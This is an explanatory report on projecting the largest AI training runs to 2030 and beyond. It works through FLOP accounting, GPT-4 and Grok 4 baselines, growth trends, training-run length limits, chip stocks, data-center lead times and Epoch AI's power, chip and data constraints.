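# Projecting AI training compute from the datacenter buildout, 2026 to 2036

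## What training compute is, and what a 100x or 10,000x rise is measured against

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps computers perform to train one AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run trillions of words of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

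Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters want to know how much will be used in the coming years. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, worldwide capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Published projections of the resulting growth in training compute range from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Whether a figure in that range is cautious or extreme depends on which quantity is growing, its starting value, and the number of years covered.

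### From chips to FLOP

Developers train models on specialised processors, chiefly Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A training run is the stretch of weeks or months in which thousands of these chips work together on one model. Its compute is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The page works through the example of iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, whose training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500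 days. At 125 trillion FLOP/s, 30% utilization and 86,400 seconds a day, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. The developer supplied only the chip-days. Epoch assumed the utilization and the number format, which determines the peak speed.

The number format matters because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second (about 2e15) on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP in either format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its recorded compute without adding chips. That doubling would be a noticeable part of a 100-fold rise but a very small part of a 10,000-fold one.

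When a developer publishes the size of its model and its training data, estimators can calculate compute without guessing at utilization. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed. This method gives 3.8e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, implying about 16 trillion tokens. The leading closed developers publish neither number, so estimators use the limited information available about hardware or infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI checked the test-score method against models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2.

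Chips differ in speed, so counts of them need a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any AI chip that matches the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Amazon's Trainium2 is worth about two-thirds of an H100 and Nvidia's newer GB200 about 2.5, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These are data-sheet speeds, and the chips' relative performance can differ on real workloads. As a rule of thumb, one H100-equivalent running for 90 days at 40% utilization delivers about 6.2e21 FLOP. Ninety days is close to the length of GPT-4's training run, and 40% is the middle of the usual utilization range.

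Companies tend to announce data centers in gigawatts, so power must also be converted into chips. The conversion uses IT power, the electricity a site can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and about 1,450 watts with its share of the other computing equipment in the building. A gigawatt of IT power therefore runs about 690,000 H100s. It runs about 480,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, so the FLOP a gigawatt provides depends on the age of the chips. Cooling and power conversion add about 8% to electricity use at an efficient site and more elsewhere, so it also matters whether a company's announced gigawatts include them.

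### One run, one developer, the world

A claim that "AI compute" will grow 1,000-fold could refer to a single training run, all the compute one developer has, or all the AI chips in the world. These differ by orders of magnitude and grow at different rates.

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 5e26 FLOP, it would take roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days under the rule of thumb above. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI's figure covers only IT power. In 90 days that capacity could deliver 1.1e28 FLOP, about 21 times the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative worldwide sales reached around 20 million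 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take a quarter or two to go from sale to operation, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. These could deliver between 7e28 and 1e29 FLOP in 90 days if they all worked on training, which never happens.

A developer also divides its chips among training models, answering users' requests (inference), and running experiments that help researchers decide what to train next, so no single model gets the whole fleet. Epoch AI concluded from media reports on OpenAI's spending that experiments took most of the company's compute in 2024, ahead of inference and the training runs for its released models. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, which is close to one Grok 4 a month. This measures only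 the site's capacity, so it doesn't establish whether anyone will devote the site to one enormous run.

What counts as one training run is partly a convention. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The count excludes failed attempts and preparatory experiments. When a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is not settled whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Training on such text could make some future totals understate the compute behind a model.

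OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why the distinction between a run's compute and a developer's total matters. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, which follows the main pass through the data and trains the model on tasks such as multi-step reasoning. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind of post-training matched one with $200 million of pretraining and the old kind. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final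 runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These spending figures come from press reports and are uncertain, but it is fairly clear that OpenAI's total grew even though its flagship model's training run shrank.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Some forecasts multiply that saving by hardware growth and call the product "effective compute". Physical compute counts only the operations that chips carry out, and it depends on buildings, electricity and chip factories.

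### Two starting points

The usual baseline is GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, which most discussions round to 2e25. OpenAI never published the number, so Epoch used secondhand reports to work out roughly which chips OpenAI used and for how long. Epoch's method page gives GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" record, the loosest of three classes, with a 90% interval of about 30-fold in either direction. That interval may overstate the uncertainty about compute, because one label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size and reflects whichever is least certain. Even so, the GPT-4 figure is best read as a convention. If GPT-4 turns out to have used 4e25 FLOP, a projection of 2e29 FLOP will be 5,000 times GPT-4 instead of 10,000 times, though the projection itself will not have changed.

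Grok 4 is the natural alternative baseline because it is the largest training run with a published estimate that shows its workings. Epoch AI started from xAI's disclosures about the hardware for the previous model, Grok 3, made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. That would cost about $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour and use about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. xAI's public statements were vague, and Epoch warns of significant uncertainty. As a rough check, the formula implies that producing 5e26 FLOP in that many H100-hours requires running the chips at 29% of their 8-bit peak, just under the usual range, or 57% of their 16-bit peak, somewhat above it. The estimate is therefore plausible, though the check is too loose to confirm it precisely. The result also suggests that the rule of thumb, which assumes 40% of the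 8-bit peak, is slightly high.

No comparable figure has been published for the closed frontier models of 2026, so a projection of "1,000 times today's models" made late that year has no public baseline. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and its analysts had noted in May that data on closed models since early 2025 was limited. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications that runs to 3 December 2026, includes a trial of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on office tasks but no estimate of the compute used to train either. Epoch had expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but no published figure yet confirms or refutes that. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about whether any developer will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. A run of that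 size would use only twice the compute of Grok 4, and some developer may well have completed one without disclosing it.

With the two documented baselines, the arithmetic looks like this. The chip counts use the rule of thumb of 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Multiple | From GPT-4 (2e25 FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | From Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 2e27 | 0.32 million | 5e28 | 8.1 million |
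| 1,000x | 2e28 | 3.2 million | 5e29 | 81 million |
| 10,000x | 2e29 | 32 million | 5e30 | 810 million |

Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, so every entry on the right is 25 times its counterpart on the left. A 100-fold rise over GPT-4 takes about a fifth of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, while a 100-fold rise over Grok 4 takes at least half of all the AI chips then running in the world. A 10,000-fold rise over GPT-4 is 2e29 FLOP, the size that the best-known projections give for a run in 2030, and needs two to three times the world's operating stock at the end of 2025. The same rise over Grok 4 is 5e30 FLOP and needs about 40 times everything that chip makers had sold by that date. The stock is growing quickly, by 2.6x in a year according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so these runs will become smaller relative to the stock, though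 the factor of 25 between the columns will stay the same.

### Turning a multiple into a yearly rate

A multiple also needs a stated time period. If compute grows by the same factor each year, that factor is the multiple raised to the power of one over the number of years. A 10,000x rise over ten years means compute grows by a factor of 10,000^(1/10), or about 2.5, each year.

| Multiple | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 6 years |
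|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 3.2x |
| 10,000x | 2.5x | 4.6x |

At 1.6x a year, compute doubles every 18 months, which is modest by the standards of the field. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, shows that performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If this continued for a decade, which is far from assured, a developer with a flat chip budget could run a training job about 54 times as large, and could reach 100x by slightly less than doubling its budget. At 4.6x a year, the rate in the bottom right of the table, compute doubles in under five and a half months. That is nearly the pace of about 5x a year that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020, but the developer has to sustain it from a far larger base.

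The annual growth rate implied by a 10,000x rise depends as much on the start date as on the end date. A run of 2e29 FLOP completed in 2030 would be a 10,000-fold rise over GPT-4 in seven years, or 3.7x a year, and a 400-fold rise over Grok 4 in five years, or 3.3x a year. But if "10,000x by 2030" means 10,000 times Grok 4, the run has to reach 5e30 FLOP, and training compute has to grow 6.3x a year, faster than the average since 2020. If the deadline is 2036 instead, the required rate drops to 2.3x a year.

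## Extending the past trend, and where it stops holding

The simplest projection continues the past growth rate of training compute, which is about 4x to 5x a year for the largest training runs. That rate is well measured, but part of it comes from training runs getting longer, which can't go on for many more years. The rest eventually depends on how fast the world adds chips.

### The measured trend

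The usual growth figure comes from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024. It counts a model as "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, so the slope gives a constant yearly multiple. To test how much the slope depends on which models are in the data, Epoch used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the same models, allowing repeats, and refitting the line. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes is the confidence interval.

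The training compute of frontier models grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. A trend line with a bend around 2018 fits much better, and it puts growth after the bend at 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x). One possible reason for the slowdown is that early researchers used far less hardware than they could have and caught up quickly, until runs above about 1e22 FLOP began to need large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but language models followed a similar path. Their training compute grew about 9.5x a year from 2017 while they caught up with the largest models in other fields, and growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5x a year after mid-2020.

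The estimated growth rate also depends on which models the analyst includes. The 4.2x figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3x a year. A more recent fit to language models that were among the five largest at release gives 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90% interval at 4x to 6x.

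A forecaster extending the trend in May 2020 would have started from GPT-3, then the largest language model, which took 3e23 FLOP to train. They would have found that training compute was growing 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x a year for the frontier. Those rates give about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for March 2023, a ninefold difference after less than three years. GPT-4's estimated 2e25 FLOP falls between the two. It also falls within the narrower range of 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP given by growth of 4x to 5x a year, but those rates were fitted with later data.

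Grok 4 is a fairer test of the trend because it came out after the 2024 study. It used 5e26 FLOP, about 1,700 times GPT-3's total, and came out just over five years after GPT-3, so compute grew roughly 4.3x a year between them. That is good support for the trend up to mid-2025, but there is no public estimate for any larger run since then, so the test can't be extended to 2026.

### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

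Training compute is the product of four factors, so its growth rate is the product of theirs. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend for each factor except utilization to data on frontier models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | about 33% |
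| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that the same study measured for training compute directly. The gap comes mostly from missing data, since many models lack an estimate for at least one component. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilization may also have added a little. It rose about 1.1x a year in the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch left it out because there were too few of them.

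The two hardware components together give 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which studied the machines instead of the models, found a similar rate. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year, because they used more chips and better ones.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start training now or wait. Starting now gives more weeks of computation. Waiting gives better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. If a run lasts L years and ends on a fixed date, and if chips and methods improve at a continuous rate g, the useful compute it delivers is proportional to

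L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time gained by starting early, and the second is the penalty for using older chips and methods. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Any longer run would lose to a competitor that started later.

The longest worthwhile training run depends on what g includes. With only chip improvement, at the rate Sevilla and colleagues assumed in 2022, it was 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms cut that to 1.2 years, and adding growing budgets cut it to 6.5 months. Budget growth matters less if a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. A case they added in May 2026 allows for this and gives 10.2 months.

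Epoch AI later updated the version with chips and algorithms. It assumed that performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by 3x a year. The natural logarithms of these are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the optimal run length, 1/g, is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Adding a month to a run means starting it a month earlier, which makes all of its computation about 11% less valuable. The extra month lengthens a six-month run by 17%, which more than makes up for that loss, but it lengthens a twelve-month run by only 8%, which doesn't.

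Algorithmic progress accounts for most of this limit and is also the least certain input. The update's range for it is 2x to 6x a year, and the formula gives a limit of 12 months at 2x and just under 6 months at 6x. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the longest worthwhile run is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x, from 38 models). That is somewhat slower than the 1.53x in the table, which covers a different period and set of models. If this trend continues, runs would reach the limit in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). The date is sensitive to the growth rate. A 90-day run takes a little over three years to grow to 8.6 months at 1.4x a year, and four years at 1.3x.

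Developers don't make the decision this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the 2022 model with 95 past runs. The average run used chips that were 2.5 years out of date, so it got only about half the computation per dollar that it could have. Within a given year, longer runs didn't use worse chips, although the model implies they should. The post also points out that a developer keeps its chips after a run ends, so buying them late is less wasteful than the model assumes. Even so, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within every upper bound except the tightest. In a reply, a member of Epoch's staff agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. A ceiling between six months and about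 a year still seems right.

So how fast can training compute grow once runs stop lengthening? There are several ways to work it out, and they disagree:

- Dividing the headline 5x by 1.4x leaves 3.6x a year.
- Dividing the directly measured 4.2x by 1.53x leaves 2.7x.
- Multiplying the two hardware trends gives 2.4x.
- Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculated what 19 frontier models would have used if each had trained for exactly one year. That total grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x.

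The last method is the most direct, and its interval includes the first three results. A rate of about 3x is a reasonable summary. The same analysis assumes that runs can last a full year, so it gives a later date, around March 2029, for when runs stop getting longer.

### Training compute and the world's chips

Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips per run. They can do this for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips, but that share can't exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the computing power used for frontier training grew about 2.4x a year, and the world's stock of Nvidia chips grew about 2.3x. If those figures are right, that computing power grew at almost the same rate as the chip stock, and total training compute grew faster because runs also got longer.

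According to newer Epoch AI data covering all the main chip makers, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is down from roughly 6x in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations, as Nvidia hadn't booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

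These are compute additions, which are easy to confuse with the compute stock. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year, while the October figure showed additions doubling every nine months. Both can be right because the stock is the sum of past additions and, after a surge like that of 2023, grows faster than additions do until the two rates converge.

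Epoch AI found that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024 and that the stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, so about 13 million were new. If additions grow 2.5x in 2026, to 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6x growth that Epoch reported in November 2026. If additions kept growing 2.5x a year after that, the stock would also grow by about 2.5x a year. If they instead stayed flat at 33 million a year, the stock would still reach about 187 million by the end of 2030, nine times its level at the end of 2025.

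Most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about 1.5x in either direction. The database also counts chips when they are delivered and never removes old ones. If the estimates are off by the same factor every year, the estimated size of the stock is wrong but its growth rate is not, so the growth rates are more reliable than the totals.

A single developer could run short of chips for its largest training run before the end of 2030, even though the world would still have enough. Grok 4's run, at 81,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, used the equivalent of 0.5% to 0.7% of the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If runs stop lengthening, training compute still grows 5x a year, and the stock of chips grows 2.5x a year, the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year and reaches roughly 19% in 2030. The Grok 4 run was also equal to about 5% of OpenAI's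 capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity only kept pace with the world's, its largest run would need all of its chips before the end of 2030.

OpenAI's capacity has been growing about 4x a year, compared with 2.5x for the world. This postpones the problem, but not for long. OpenAI already had 10% to 15% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025, and at those rates it would have all of them in four to five years. In a milder example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, grow a third faster than the world, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, growth of 4x a year would require worldwide capital spending to more than double annually, even with chips getting cheaper.

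### The lead-time argument

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow sooner because of how investors plan. No investor will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the cost is enormous and the return is unknown. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. But larger increases take longer to build, so investors wait longer for each new round of evidence.

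| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

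Epoch AI concluded from these estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. It applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. The accumulating delays would push the date to about 2035 and lower the average growth rate to 1.5x a year. These rates are for dollar value. If performance per dollar rises 35% to 49% a year, 1.5x growth in dollar value means 2.0x to 2.3x growth in computing power.

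The argument depends on lead times getting longer. A fixed two-year delay makes every data center open two years later but doesn't change the growth rate, as long as companies keep starting larger projects before the earlier ones open. Epoch also listed reasons the argument could be wrong: xAI built the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days, permits can start before funding is settled, and the added delay per tenfold increase might be as little as four months. The slowdown would also affect a developer's total compute before it affected training runs, which could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of the total.

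The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI's computing power grew 3.7x in 2024 and 4.5x in 2025, by the year-end estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, both well above the 2.2x the argument started from. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

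The estimate of building times has been more accurate. Epoch AI finds that gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years, at the lower end of the two to three years in the table. The argument was wrong about investors' patience, since they have paid for larger sites without waiting for results from the previous ones. But this is only a partial test, because with a two-year building time, most of the large sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 came from decisions made before the argument appeared. The longest delays, for new chip factories, have also barely had an effect yet. If investors lost confidence in 2026, operating capacity wouldn't fully reflect it until 2028.

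### Rates to carry forward to 2030

The table below starts from Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in 2025, and applies each rate for five years. The last column again assumes 90 days at 40% utilization.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of GPT-4 | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5x | 1.6e30 FLOP | 3,100x | 78,000x | 250 million |
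| Low end of the trend | 4x | 5.1e29 FLOP | 1,000x | 26,000x | 82 million |
| Trend until 2027, then growth with the stock | 5x, then 2.5x | 2.0e29 FLOP | 390x | 9,800x | 31 million |
| Run length fixed from 2025 | 3.2x | 1.7e29 FLOP | 340x | 8,400x | 27 million |
| Growth with the stock from 2025 | 2.5x | 4.9e28 FLOP | 98x | 2,400x | 7.9 million |
| Lead times slow the buildout | 2x | 1.6e28 FLOP | 32x | 800x | 2.6 million |

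The top two rows are hard to defend as forecasts for 2030. They hold only if runs keep lengthening past the point where longer runs are worthwhile, or if the largest run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. They also have a large statistical uncertainty, because the 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year compounds to a range of 5e29 to 4e30 FLOP after five years. The bottom row describes a slowdown that the evidence doesn't yet show but that is still possible for the end of the decade.

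That leaves the three middle rows, from 5e28 to 2e29 FLOP. The upper end is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which matches the best-known projections for 2030. It assumes a run of about 1.3e28 FLOP in 2027, 25 times as much as Grok 4. Such a run would need 2 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 700,000 for 8.6 months, and OpenAI alone had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The hardware is therefore within reach, but a developer with more compute may choose to use it for something other than a larger run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

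The size of the largest training run in 2030 depends more on when the fast growth ends than on the growth rate afterwards. If growth in training compute slowed to the growth rate of the stock in 2025 instead of 2027, the largest run in 2030 would be a quarter as large. If training compute grew 3.2x a year after 2027 instead of 2.5x, the largest run would be about twice as large.

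## How the best-known projections reach their numbers

The claim that training compute could grow 10,000-fold comes mainly from Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. Epoch estimated the largest training run that the supply of each input, such as electricity or chips, would allow by 2030, because a growth rate alone can't show whether there will be enough of them. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. Other well-known projections give similar numbers, but most share data or methods with Epoch's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

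### Where 2e29 comes from

Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024, and let compute grow 4.1x a year for six years:

3.8e25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2e29

Epoch got the figure of 2e29 FLOP by extending the trend in training compute to 2030. It then examined whether electricity, chips, training data or communication delays between chips would stop a developer from reaching that figure.

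The 10,000x figure is the increase over GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The increase is only 4,000-fold over the largest runs of mid-2024, at about 5e25 FLOP, and 400-fold over Grok 4. The result also depends a good deal on the starting model. Growth of 4.1x a year from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, would give 1.6e30 FLOP by 2030, eight times Epoch's figure. Llama 3.1 came out two years after GPT-4 finished training, with only about twice the compute, so a projection that starts from Llama 3.1 includes a period of slow growth.

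The table shows what Epoch found for each constraint. The ranges are 80% intervals.

| Constraint | What one run could have in 2030 | Largest run | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 FLOP | 500x–15,000x |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 FLOP | 1,000x–100,000x |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 FLOP | 5,000x–250,000x |
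| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 FLOP | 3,000x–10 million x |
| Communication delay | Runs of up to about nine months | 3e30–1e32 FLOP | 150,000x–5 million x |

To get these ranges, Epoch AI gave each input a low, middle and high value and ran a simulation that drew from the resulting distributions. It also linked inputs that are likely to move together. When the simulated power supply grows quickly, for example, chip production usually does too.

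The tightest constraint sets the size of the run. A developer can choose between one campus and several sites, so the larger of those two limits applies. Power is then the constraint most likely to limit the run, followed by chips. The headline figure of 2e29 FLOP is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP that power allows across several sites. The interval implies roughly a 10% chance that power would hold the largest run below 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the headline figure.

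### How much power the run would need

To estimate the power a training run needs, Epoch AI allowed about 1,700 watts for each H100, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so the run needed about 27 MW.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes to hold down its power demand:

- Chips do more work per watt each year. The historical rate of 1.28x a year gives roughly 4x by 2030.
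- Meta used 16-bit arithmetic. Switching to 8-bit doubles the number of operations per watt.
- Runs get longer. At 20% a year they triple in length by 2030, from Llama's 72 days to about 216.

Together these make a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is roughly 6 GW (5.6 GW before rounding).

The rule of thumb from the first section gives nearly the same answer. At 40% utilization, 2e29 FLOP in 216 days takes 13.4 million H100-equivalents. They would draw 23 GW at 1,700 watts each, or 5.7 GW if chips become four times as efficient.

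The length of the run is the weakest of the three factors. A longer run uses the same energy but spreads it over more days, so the developer needs less power at any one time. A run of 90 days instead of 216 would need about 13.5 GW, and a run of 60 days would need about 20 GW. At about seven months, the 216-day run is within the 8.6-month limit discussed in the previous section, but developers may not want to wait that long for a model.

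### How much power one developer could get

Epoch AI based its estimate of the power available to a single campus mostly on announced plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus called Stargate that might reach 5 GW by 2030. Epoch thought any local cluster was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, because it expected all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest US hub, to total about that much by then.

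A training run at a 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP. In 100 days it would reach about 7e28. Since Epoch assumed elsewhere that runs would last two to nine months, its headline figure depends on training one model across several sites.

To estimate the power available across several sites, Epoch started with all US data centers:

1. Total capacity was about 40 GW in 2024. Growing 15% a year, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030.
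2. Data centers that don't run AI used about 37 GW of this. At 8% a year they would need about 60 GW by 2030.
3. That leaves about 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW it had at the end of 2023.
4. One company could put 26% of the AI capacity into a single run, which comes to about 8 GW.

The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the assumed growth rate change it a lot. If total capacity grows 10% a year, about 11 GW is left for AI, compared with about 60 GW if it grows 20% a year. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable, which is a large part of why its range for one training run is 2 to 45 GW.

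The 26% share is the product of two guesses. Epoch assumed that the best-supplied company would have 33% of US AI capacity, because Google appeared to own about that share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. It also assumed the company would put 80% of its capacity into the training run. The argument for 80% is that a developer splits its compute evenly between training and inference. If its training compute grows 4x in a year, a quarter of the new total is enough to serve last year's models, which strictly leaves 75% to train new ones.

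This is a generous assumption, because it leaves nothing for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. It also affects whether 2e29 FLOP is feasible, because a run of that size needs 6 GW, which is 20% of the 30 GW available for AI in the country.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of an all-out effort to build power plants but didn't model one. In 2024, building and running gas plants would have added about $6,000, or 20%, to the cost of a $30,000 H100. By 2030, Epoch expected a dollar to buy eight times as much computing power, with each unit using a quarter of the electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore need twice as much power, and the extra cost would rise to 40%. Developers could afford that, but new transmission lines take about ten years and a new power plant waits about five for a grid connection, so Epoch kept to the growth that utilities and independent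 analysts were forecasting.

### Chips, data and delay

A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 16 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get 20% of the supply, the world has to produce roughly 80 to 100 million. Epoch AI expected a larger supply. Its middle estimate left 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run after allowing for other developers and inference, enough to deliver 9e29 FLOP. At the 26% share, that implies a world stock of nearly 400 million.

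Epoch expected chip production to be limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. It projected from manufacturers' plans that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually. It didn't expect a shortage of silicon wafers, since 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips.

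The data estimate uses the Chinchilla rule, a finding that a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, the rule ties compute to the square of the dataset:

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs around 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could supply about another 400 trillion if each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. Epoch's range for that figure runs from 2 to 290, and because compute scales with the square of dataset size, the final estimate is even more uncertain.

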